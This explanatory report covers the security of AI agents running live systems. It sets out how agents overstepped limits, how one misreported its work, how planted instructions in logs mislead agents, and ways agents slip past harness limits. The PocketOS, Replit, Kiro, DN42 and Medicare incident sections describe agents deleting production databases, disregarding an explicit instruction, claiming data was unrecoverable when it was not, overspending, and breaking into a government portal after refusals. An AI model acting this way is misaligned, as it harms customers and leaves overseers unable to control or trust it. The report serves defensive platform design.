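Where possible, an ordinary program, rather than a language model, should summarize logs and job progress, since an average loss or a count of errors can't contain an instruction. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) planted instructions in security logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, with 200 logs in each condition. The model was much more vulnerable when summarizing logs than when classifying them or recommending a response. A language model that writes progress summaries could pass an attacker's message on to the agent in a form that looks more trustworthy.

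Shah recommends limiting what the agent can do:

- Give an agent that diagnoses problems read-only tools. It can still recommend a harmful repair, but it can't carry one out.
- Require a person's approval before any command changes the infrastructure.
- Check each proposed command by type. Reads can go ahead automatically, while changes to permissions and arbitrary shell commands should be blocked.

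These measures work even if nobody detects the attack. Platforms can also filter the logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which crafted requests planted false information and led agents to compromise the systems they managed. A filter that used the records' structure blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. Such a filter can treat fields that outsiders control, like a browser name, differently from fields that the platform fills in.

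### Why people still need dashboards

Bubna said Modal makes much of its monitoring available through the command line so that agents can investigate problems, but people still have to interpret the results and make judgment calls. He suggested that good dashboards may now matter more than reading the code, because people read less of it. Modal has a commercial interest in this view, since its platform includes a dashboard, but the O'Reilly case supports it, because a person noticed that progress had stopped.

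A chart can show all 10,000 loss values at once. A person may spot the spike at step 4312, or a slow decline in speed that never crosses an alert threshold, without knowing to look for either. The person can also use the dashboard to check the agent's report. If the agent misread the logs, its report will repeat the mistake, but the platform's charts don't depend on the agent's conclusions.

The two interfaces should therefore lead to the same job. Modal has a command that opens an app's dashboard in a browser, and its SDK can return a link to a particular object's page. An agent can include that link beside the job's identifier in its report so the person can open the evidence directly.

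## What has gone wrong when agents operated live systems?

A live system, or production system, is one that real customers use, rather than a copy kept for testing. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show what agents can do to live systems: two deleted databases, an interrupted AWS service, a runaway bill and a break-in at a government website. Most accounts of these cases come from people with a reason to blame someone else.

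### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. PocketOS hosted both the copy and the live system on Railway.

The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for a credential that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway one request, which took nine seconds and deleted the volume holding the live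 database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it chose the action. Railway does confirm the important facts, including the stored credential and the request.

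Three properties of the platform turned a wrong guess into a disaster:

- The credential covered everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway never warned him about this. Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) is that narrower credentials existed, but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.
- The deletion was immediate. Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, while the API deleted it at once.
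- The backups disappeared with the data. Crane could find nothing newer than a three-month-old copy.

Railway is only partly right about the narrower credentials. The script credentials Abdelwahab lists are limited by account, workspace, project or environment, not by type of operation. A credential for managing the live system's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete its database.

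The next day was a Saturday, and rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, according to Abdelwahab.

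Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and promised to make the scope of each credential clearer. It could have acted sooner. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread doesn't show whether an agent or a person made the deletion request.

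### Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit Agent. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that studies data systems for agents, lists this case and PocketOS as examples of what happens when agents can change shared data.

The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both development and the live application. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan work without changing anything.

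The false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion, if Lemkin had believed it and started again from nothing.

### Kiro at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources.

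Amazon says the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China. The rest of AWS kept working, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. DAPLab's description of the incident as "a 13-hour AWS outage" makes it sound much larger than it was.

Amazon attributes the incident to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. The engineer had broader permissions than expected. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default and that users decide which actions it may take. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees who spoke to the Financial Times say the company treated its AI tools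 as an extension of the person operating them. An agent treated this way has the same permissions as the engineer using it.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account can both be true, because a faulty role can permit a deletion that the agent then decides to carry out. Amazon sells both the agent and the platform, so it has an interest in blaming "user error" rather than either product. Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, but it has never made public its internal report on the cause.

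### The DN42 bill

DN42 is a hobbyist network that works like a small private internet, mostly on cheap rented servers. In May 2026 an operator asked an agent to scan it for open ports, the points where a machine accepts connections. The operator set a deadline and gave the agent full access to an AWS account. InfoQ (2026), drawing on an account by the network engineer Lan Tian, presents the case as the most detailed example of a pattern in which an agent, or someone using a stolen agent credential, spends thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

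The agent itself decided what the job required, and its credential allowed it to rent almost anything. The platform's warnings were also too slow to help, because cloud billing alerts lag about a day behind spending. If an agent starts 50 machines at $3 an hour each, the bill reaches $3,600 by the time an alert arrives 24 hours later. A person who forgot to turn off one such machine would owe $72 after the same delay.

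A backup can't undo a charge, so the customer has to pay it or persuade the provider to waive it. This makes a limit that stops spending in advance (discussed in a later section) more useful than a faster alert.

### The Medicare portal

In the other four cases, the system's owner had chosen to let an agent in, but the Australian government had not chosen to let in OpenAI's agent.

On 19 June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a website where the public can generate statistical reports about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to the timeline in Information Age's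 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The headline of iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the finding about credentials.

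The agent might have entered the site simply by following its directions. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that archived code showed the site sent visitors to an address that required no login. A 2025 upgrade had added a login page but also signed in any guest automatically. This explains why the agent needed no password, but not how it ran its own instructions on the server, which OpenAI described in its email. Services Australia's security staff also confirmed that the site had a vulnerability.

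No data had been deleted, so there was nothing to restore, and nobody can undo the reading of a file. Discovery took the longest. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

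The portal was offline by late September. The government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response to it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October about stronger internal measures, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

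The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this created no new duty to report (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

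### The cases compared

| Case | Breadth of the credential | Immediate deletion? | Did backups share the data's fate? | Were test and live systems separate? | Who noticed, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Whole account | Yes, through the API | Customer's backups appeared lost; off-site copies survived | Yes, but one credential reached both | The founder, within ten minutes |
| Replit | The application's live database | Yes | No, the rollback worked | No | The user |
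| Kiro at AWS | Broader than expected | Environment deleted and rebuilt | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| DN42 | Full AWS access | Nothing deleted | Does not apply | Does not apply | Billing alerts lag by about a day |
| Medicare portal | None needed | Nothing deleted | Does not apply | A training run reached a live website | OpenAI, within 54 days; the site's owner after 84, from OpenAI's email |

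People notice deletions because something stops working, but spending and unauthorised reading leave the system running normally, so they can continue until somebody checks a bill or a log.

The PocketOS row also shows that separate environments are not enough. The agent was working in the company's staging copy, but a credential on the same machine gave it access to production.

### Could a hurried employee have done the same?

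At PocketOS, anyone holding that credential could have deleted the live database with one request. But an employee would probably have used the dashboard, which would have given them 48 hours to undo the mistake. An employee also seems less likely to have searched through unrelated files for a more powerful credential after the first one failed. The agent reached the dangerous request because it kept trying, and it acted too quickly for Crane to interrupt.

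A developer with access to Lemkin's database could have emptied it by running the wrong command. People do this often enough that most companies keep developers away from live data. But the agent also disregarded an explicit instruction, then confidently gave false information about whether the data could be recovered.

Amazon told reporters that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action." This is true of the permissions, but an engineer changing a working system will usually hesitate before deleting all of it. Rebuilding from nothing can look like a tidy solution to an agent because it has no experience of the calls that follow when customers lose a service.

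The DN42 operator could have rented the same machines by hand, but it would have taken longer, and the prices would have been on the screen. An employee doing the same job would also have had time to consider whether a hobby network justified the expense.

The Medicare portal is the exception, because a hurried researcher whose request for data failed would normally look elsewhere or write to the agency. Few would know how to make the server run their instructions, and those who did would know they were breaking in. Martin reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, the agent found a way around blocks after repeated refusals. Martin also cites an analysis by the research lab Transluce, which linked similar groups of agents to attacks on three other websites in May and June. The agents used standard hacking techniques, such as entering database commands into a web form, while doing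 ordinary data-collection tasks.

### An unreliable model or a badly designed platform?

Abdelwahab's post emphasises the agent. He argues that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and often keeps going after a mistake when a person would ask for help. The cases above are good evidence for this. PocketOS was using what was then Anthropic's flagship model, with written safety rules, and Lemkin had given a direct order, but the deletions still happened.

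Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the platform's API and credentials. DAPLab similarly argues that better models aren't enough, because a rare but unlimited loss can outweigh many small gains, and only the environment can guarantee that such a loss won't happen.

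The platform explanation is more useful for the two deleted databases. A more careful model would make a wrong deletion less likely, but a 48-hour delay makes it reversible, whether the mistake comes from a model, a faulty script or a tired employee. The delay also doesn't require the platform to predict which model its customers will use next year. The forum thread from 13 April suggests that the lack of a delay was already hurting Railway's customers.

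But the protection has to cover every route an agent can take. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived credentials, and claims that an agent using it can't "go rogue". The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's official tools by calling the API directly with a credential it found on the disk. An agent with a shell could do the same even while connected to the MCP server. The change to the API itself would have protected Crane. Limiting credentials to one task, which the next section covers, would have helped too.

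The platform explanation is much less convincing for the Medicare portal. The site was badly secured, and the government was right to look for others like it. But many other sites are badly secured too, and their owners never agreed to take part in OpenAI's training. OpenAI could restrict what its agents reached, while Services Australia didn't know the agents existed. Greater ability also made this case worse, since a weaker model might have given up after the first refusal. Ability alone doesn't make an agent respect a refusal, although a more capable model might have understood PocketOS's environments better and left the database alone.

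### How often does this happen?

We can't calculate how often agents fail on live systems from published incidents, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. Five disasters in ten thousand runs would be a reason to stop using agents there, while five in ten billion might compare well with human staff.

The published cases are also an unusual sample. Crane wrote his post partly to attract reporters, the Kiro story depended on leaks, and the Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI went back through old runs. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but a comparison would require counts of changes and failures for both agents and people.

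OpenAI's review at least has a known scale of billions of runs, but those runs come from training and evaluation, where agents may behave differently from the ones customers use. In September, the company expected the review to take months longer.

Hosting companies could produce better figures. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions customers reverse and compare those made through the dashboard with those made through the API. If it could also recognise which API requests came from agents, it could begin to estimate a failure rate for agents.

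## How can a platform tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

The request that deleted PocketOS's database carried a credential that Crane had created, so the credential gave Railway no sign that an agent was using it. Platforms rarely used to need more than an account name. If the account was `maria`, then Maria had typed the command or set up the script that sent it. When agents work under the same account, the name leaves up to four questions open:

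- Which program is calling? It could be Claude Code, Codex or an ordinary script.
- Which model is choosing the actions? One harness can run several models.
- Which task is it working on? Maria may have five agents busy with different things.
- Who is the principal? The account may belong to a company that serves thousands of people.

A platform that wants to stop one runaway task without interrupting Maria's other four needs to know the task, while one that wants to send a bill needs the principal. The common methods answer different questions:

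| Method | Program | Model | Task | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared label | Yes, if the label is true | No | No | No |
| A person's own credential | No | No | No | Yes |
| Service user | Usually | No | No | Only the organisation |
| Delegated credential | Yes | Only if the issuer adds it | Only if the issuer adds it | Yes |

The hardest fact to establish is which model the agent uses. A harness can report its model, but the platform receives only the harness's requests, so it can't check the report. Reliable proof would probably have to come from the company that runs the model.

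### Labels that agents give themselves

Hugging Face's usage counts rely on labels set by the agents' harnesses. Claude Code sets the environment variable `CLAUDECODE`, Codex sets `CODEX_SANDBOX`, and any other harness can set the general `AI_AGENT`. The `hf` tool reads these variables and adds `agent/` and the harness's name to the user-agent, a short text that identifies a program to a server. Developers can get a new harness recognised by Hugging Face by opening a pull request that adds an entry to a public file.

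This process requires no proof of identity. A script that sets `CLAUDECODE` counts as Claude Code, and an agent that sends its own requests with curl gets no label. Such labels are acceptable for statistics and output formats, where a false one only distorts a count or produces the wrong kind of table, but they would be a poor basis for permissions. If a platform refused deletions from labelled agents, an agent could remove the variable and try again, much as the PocketOS agent looked for another credential when the first one failed.

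A platform can also guess from behaviour, since coding agents leave recognisable patterns in their web requests. But those patterns may change with the next version of a harness, and some people's scripts will look like agents.

### Borrowed logins and service users

Many agents use a person's login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because the platform can't distinguish the agent from the person whose rights it uses. If Maria's agent starts a job at three in the morning, the records show that Maria started it, and she can't prove that she didn't. She also can't cancel the agent's access without cancelling her own.

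In *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns against handing credentials to agents. The post describes people as already commonly giving agents both personal and company credentials, and singles out finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who approved a transaction. It also notes that an agent could ask its user for a password through MCP, which lets agents request more information during a task. The protocol's specification warns developers against this use.

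A service user, an account that belongs to a program, identifies which agent acted but doesn't on its own identify whom the agent acted for. In the guide from OpenFGA, a system for managing permissions, an agent is a member of a project in its own right. An agent called `triage-bot` can read every issue in its project but can't delete any. If an administrator assigns it one issue directly, it can edit that issue and no others. If forty employees send it requests, the records show what `triage-bot` did but not whose request led to a particular edit, unless the application stores that separately.

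Service users also tend to have long-lived keys. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from Cloudflare, points out that such a key stays valid after the few minutes an agent needs it, and can remain in memory or a log where someone else may find it.

### A credential that identifies both

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credential, tied to the person or system that operates it. Much of the technology for this already exists in OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. OAuth credentials are called "tokens", but they are unrelated to the tokens a model reads.

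RFC 8693, the standard that Jones co-wrote, describes how to trade one credential for another. Suppose person H wants agent X to do task T on a compute platform until 14:10:

1. X's harness sends two credentials to an authorization server, the service that issues credentials for the platform. One represents H and the other represents X.
2. The server checks both. H's credential may include a field called `may_act`, which lists who is allowed to act for H.
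3. If its policy permits, the server issues a new, short-lived credential that identifies H as the principal and X as the actor.
4. X's harness presents the new credential to the platform with each request.

The contents could look like this, with the time written out for readability:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example",
  "aud":   "https://compute.example",
  "sub":   "person-H",
  "act":   { "sub": "agent-X" },
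  "scope": "jobs:create logs:read",
  "task":  "T",
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "fingerprint of X's key" },
  "exp":   "14:10"
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the platform that should accept the credential. `sub` identifies the principal, `act` identifies the current actor, and `scope` lists the permissions. RFC 8693 has no field for the task, so the issuer has to add one that the platform can interpret.

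An ordinary OAuth credential works for anyone who holds it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published by Fett, Campbell and colleagues as RFC 9449, ties the credential to a cryptographic key. The harness keeps the private key and signs a small proof for every request. The platform checks the proof against the key's fingerprint, which the credential stores as `jkt` inside the `cnf` field. The `jkt` fingerprint comes from RFC 9449, and the `cnf` field from an older standard, RFC 7800. A thief who copies the credential from a log can't use it without the private key.

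This would have helped at PocketOS only if the key had been somewhere the agent couldn't reach. An agent that finds a credential will also find its key if both are in the same folder. Silverlock therefore has the harness hold the key and never show it to the model. He also notes that the proof covers the request's type and address but not its body, so a compromised program between the harness and the platform could change eight GPUs to eighty without invalidating the proof.

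### When one agent calls another

Suppose X asks a second agent, Y, to read the logs. Y's harness exchanges the credential it received for a new one, in which these fields have changed:

```
  "act":   { "sub": "agent-Y",
             "act": { "sub": "agent-X" } },
  "scope": "logs:read",
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "fingerprint of Y's key" },
  "exp":   "14:05"
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. H is still the principal. The record has several weaknesses, even though it looks complete.

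RFC 8693 makes the earlier actors "informational only", so the platform has to judge the request only by H, Y and the other main fields. A rule such as "nothing that began with agent X may touch the live system" therefore can't rely on the nested entry. An actor's entry also can't have its own expiry time.

Cancelling a credential may not cancel those later in the chain, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old credential and the new one. If H cancels X's credential at 13:55, Y's can keep working until 14:05 unless developers have built a way to pass the cancellation on. The standard also doesn't require Y to get fewer permissions than X; that depends on the authorization server's policy.

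A credential's delegation history could be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker with two genuine credentials could combine their nested entries into a chain of events that never happened, because nobody signs the individual steps. An authorization server normally signs the finished credential, which prevents later changes, so the weak point is probably a server that signs a history from elsewhere without checking it.

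Finally, X might skip the exchange and give its own credential to Y. The platform could then identify only X. Proof of possession makes this harder, since Y would also need X's key.

Two drafts try to fix problems with the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record it, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether anyone can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for describing an actor, because organisations currently have no consistent one. Until organisations agree on a format, a chain is most dependable within a single company, where one authorization server issues every credential.

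### How can an agent open an account?

All these methods assume that an account already exists. Registration usually requires a browser, a payment card and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out). Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST that companies built bot detection to block automation rather than to recognise authorised agents.

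The simplest solution is for a person to register once and approve the agent afterwards. Hugging Face's login code works this way. *AAuth* (White, 2025) proposes something similar for OAuth. The agent requests access, then checks back or keeps a connection open until it gets an answer. In White's example, the resulting credential lasts 15 minutes. This approach invites phishing, because a scammer can start a request, send the code to a victim and claim that it is a routine security check. If the victim approves, the scammer's agent gets access.

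Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, has written a newer, unrelated draft that is also called AAuth. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would remove the registration form by making an agent's first request to a platform serve as its registration. Each agent creates its own key and gets a credential from its agent provider, a service that vouches for the agent's identity. The agent then signs its first request. The platform fetches the provider's public keys from a known web address, checks the signature, and either serves the request, refuses it, or sends back a link where a person has to log in.

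This makes it easy to create many accounts. If a platform gives new users $10 of free computing, someone with 1,000 invented identities could collect $10,000. Hardt acknowledges that the credential identifying a person proves only that the same person has returned, not who they are. Each platform also receives a different pseudonym for the person, so one company's agents can look like many unrelated customers. An optional field identifies the organisation, which lets a platform limit or refuse all of that organisation's agents together. But an abuser has good reason to omit it, and the platform can then only refuse everyone who uses the same identity service.

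Payment is a separate problem. One of the two proposals Hardt cites for it is x402, from 2025, in which a server replies with a price and the client pays and repeats the request. Charging for every request would discourage mass registration better than a CAPTCHA does. But it would also let a thief rent machines with stolen funds, and a platform that requires only payment may never learn who the principal is. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials for agents that are tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as being at an early stage.

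### What do the standards settle?

RFC 8693 and RFC 9449 are finished standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). AAuth is one person's draft, which the IETF has not adopted. It has four implementations, all listed in the draft as "exploratory".

*Agent Auth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) is still changing. In January, Hardt promised verified identity for the agent as well as the user. The 25 September version has five modes of access, and in three of them the platform never receives the agent's identifier. Hardt wants people to be able to switch to another company's agent without losing their account, and he wants to stop platforms from favouring particular agents. He also removed the `act` field because, in his view, a platform already knows who signed the request, can't evaluate the agents further up the chain, and doesn't need to know which tools a person uses. Instead, a "person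 server" chosen by the person approves each step and keeps the history.

That argument works well for an online shop but less well for a compute platform. If a fault in an agent product deletes disks, the platform would want to find every job the product started, and in those three modes it would need outside help to do so. It could avoid this by choosing the mode in which it runs its own login, which lets it identify both the person and the agent.

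In AAuth, an agent can propose a "mission", a plain-language description of the work, for the person to approve. The platform receives only a hash of the mission, which lets it group requests by task without revealing what the task is. Helper agents get their own identifiers, such as `aauth:planner.7f3c+search1@vendor.example`, but can't create helpers of their own.

Hardt also rejects a rule that many security engineers would take for granted, that a second agent should never have more authority than the first. His example is a booking service that has to charge a card through a payment company, which the traveller's agent could never do directly. NIST, by contrast, points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which aims to reduce authority at each step. Hardt's example is convincing when one established business calls another, but much less so when one model has just started both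 agents.

In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking which information must accompany an agent's identity, and whether that identity should be fixed or last for one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Responding to a separate NIST request for information on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, wrote that people and agents expect more detailed control than existing identity systems provide. In September, NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting credentials from misuse, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

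The NIST project focuses on agents inside a company. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that it excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now. Public compute platforms receive such agents, so the project is unlikely to help these platforms much yet.

### What should a record of actions contain?

After an incident, someone has to work out what an agent did and on whose behalf. Silverlock lists the fields that such a record needs. Applied to the training job, an entry could look like this:

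```
time:       13:52:07
principal:  person-H
actor:      agent-X
task:       T
operation:  create job
requested:  8 GPUs for 10 hours, project email-model
decision:   allowed by platform policy, version 12
outcome:    job 418 started
request:    51c2
```

The type of operation is important because an agent that read 10,000 records has caused a different problem from one that changed them. The request number lets an investigator match this entry with others from the harness and the network. The platform should log refused requests too, since a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around a limit.

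The platform should write this record itself, or take it from another system outside the model. An agent's own report can be false, as in Hugging Face's tests and the Replit case. Text planted by an attacker can change what a model reports as well as what it does. AAuth includes a service where agents log their own actions, which helps explain why an agent did something. But Hardt concedes that no accountable party observes the tools an agent uses on its own machine, so that part of the log depends on the agent's account.

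No single system records everything an agent does. A platform records the job it started but not the files the agent read on Maria's laptop, and a network monitor may record a connection but not its contents. Silverlock recommends stating these gaps so that nobody mistakes an empty log for proof that nothing happened.

The keys agents sign with are short-lived, and once a provider has withdrawn a key, nobody can fetch it to check an old signature. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, and many keys would have been withdrawn by then. Hardt advises platforms that need lasting evidence to save, when a request arrives, the signed request, the key, the result of the signature check and a trusted timestamp.

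These measures reduce the principal's privacy, because a detailed record of an agent's work also shows what its principal was researching, when, and for which client. In AAuth each agent belongs to exactly one person, so if an agent's identifier were the same everywhere, companies could combine their records and track that person across services. Using a different pseudonym at each platform makes this harder, but the agent signs with the same key everywhere, so platforms can still match it by comparing keys. The person server is an even bigger concern, because it receives every access request in the modes that use it for authorisation.

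A platform can reduce the privacy risk by recording operations and leaving out prompts, model responses and file contents, which Silverlock considers unnecessary for a useful log. It can also limit who may read the log and delete old entries. Deciding how long to keep them is harder. A platform that deleted its records after 30 days would protect its customers' privacy, but it would have nothing left to examine if an email like OpenAI's arrived after that.

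## What should an agent be allowed to reach, change and spend?

A record of actions helps after an incident, but by then the agent may have deleted the database or spent the money. Preventing this requires enforced limits. A prompt instruction such as "never touch production" is the easiest limit to write, but it only influences the model. The model can misjudge which system is production, as it did at PocketOS, or obey a contrary instruction hidden in a file. For this reason, AWS advises customers on its security blog to put their controls outside the agent's reasoning.

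Better models make mistakes less often, but agents take many steps. In his December keynote, Garman calculated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about 35% of the time, as Mzekandaba reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (2026). The correct figure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a single error ruins the task. Agents often notice and correct their errors, though they can't undo a permanent deletion.

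### Where can a limit sit?

A limit can sit in the harness, in the platform's permission check, or in the network.

| Place | What it can check | How an agent could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool, the operation and its details | Run a program that contacts the service directly |
| Platform's permission check | Every request to the platform, whichever tool sent it | Find a more powerful credential |
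| Network | The destination of each connection, including those from programs the agent started | Send data to a permitted destination |

A credential without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the PocketOS agent, and so would a network rule that blocked Railway's API. Limits on Railway's official tools wouldn't have helped, because the agent called the API directly.

Silverlock recommends enforcing limits in both the harness and the network, using separate software, so that a bug in one doesn't disable the other. Both should refuse anything that the task's policy doesn't explicitly allow. They depend on the same record of what the task may do, and should refuse everything if that record becomes unavailable.

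### Modal's separate areas for agents

Modal relies mainly on the platform's permission check. It divides each customer's account, called a workspace, into environments, each with its own programs, storage and secrets. A separate environment used to offer little protection from an agent because, according to an early version of Modal's *Service Users*, a service user had the same permissions as any member of the workspace.

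In May 2026, Duruk and Sabri introduced Restricted Environments in *Role-Based Access Control for Humans and Agents*. Only chosen people and service users can deploy or change anything in a Restricted Environment. Duruk and Sabri recommend giving an agent its own service user that can make changes only in an environment set aside for agents. Developers use their own accounts, and a different service user deploys finished code to production.

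Suppose a company has Modal environments called `agent`, `test` and `prod`, and restricts `prod`. A script that the agent runs in `agent` can't look up the production database's password, because Modal blocks lookups into a Restricted Environment from outside. But code inside a Restricted Environment can still use resources in any unrestricted one. If the company restricted only `agent`, it would protect the agent's work from programs in other environments, but the agent's scripts could still use resources in `prod`.

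Under the same rule, an agent whose service user has no access to `test` could deploy a program in `agent` that looks up resources in `test`, because Modal checks a service user's permissions separately from those of running code. A company therefore needs to restrict every environment that contains anything valuable.

Modal has tightened the defaults since the launch. Duruk and Sabri wrote that only users and agents assigned to a Restricted Environment could see its logs. But according to Modal's guide *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* in June, every member of the workspace could still read them, and a new service user could change anything in every unrestricted environment. By November, Modal had rewritten the guide. Administrators can now hide a Restricted Environment from ordinary members, and a new service user starts with no access to any environment.

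The permissions are still coarse. An agent that can deploy a program in an environment can also delete everything else in it, so a company should keep only replaceable data there. Customers can also undo the protection themselves. In a July statement quoted by Willison (2026), Akshat Bubna said that one customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that a rogue agent had used it.

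Duruk and Sabri also listed features that Modal had only planned in May:

| Planned in May 2026 | What Modal offers now |
|---|---|
| Spending limits for each agent | Monthly budgets for each environment, but none for an individual agent |
| Time limits for each agent | An optional expiry time for each service user |
| Control of permissions from programs | Commands that create service users and assign their roles, and a way to create them from Python |
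| Permissions for individual resources | Roles still cover an entire environment |
| Restricted Environments by default | Still optional |

Modal doesn't give a launch date for the budgets. A company can approximate a per-agent limit by giving each agent its own environment. The expiry time, which Modal describes in its instructions for creating service users, limits how long an agent can send requests but not how long its jobs run.

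### Cloudflare's ceiling for each task

A Modal service user keeps the same permissions from one task to the next until someone changes them. Silverlock's Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in 2026, sets permissions separately for each task. It is a proposed architecture without performance measurements, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network service the architecture requires.

Someone first writes a template for a type of task, such as training a model on one dataset. When a task starts, the platform compares the template with what the person may do and what the agent service may do. The agent gets only what all of them allow, which Silverlock calls the capability ceiling:

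| | Datasets it may read | GPUs it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A, B and C | 8 |
| Agent service | A and B | 4 |
| Task template | A | 2 |
| **Capability ceiling** | **A** | **2** |

The agent can use at most the datasets that appear in all three sets: {A, B, C} ∩ {A, B} ∩ {A} = {A}. The number of GPUs it can use is capped at the smallest of the three limits: min(8, 4, 2) = 2. The dataset's owner can add limits, but nobody can loosen these during the task.

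The person's row stops people from using an agent to get data they couldn't read themselves. If a colleague who may read only C started the same task, the intersection would be empty, so the agent could read nothing. The agent's row limits the damage from a faulty agent, even when an administrator with access to everything starts it. The template's row keeps the task narrow. If dataset A contains a hidden instruction to copy dataset B, the platform refuses the agent's request for B, even though both the person and the agent service may read it.

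Before each action, the system finalizes the complete request, including the recipient and any details that affect its scope. It checks that request against the ceiling and then carries it out unchanged.

### Removing permissions after a sensitive read

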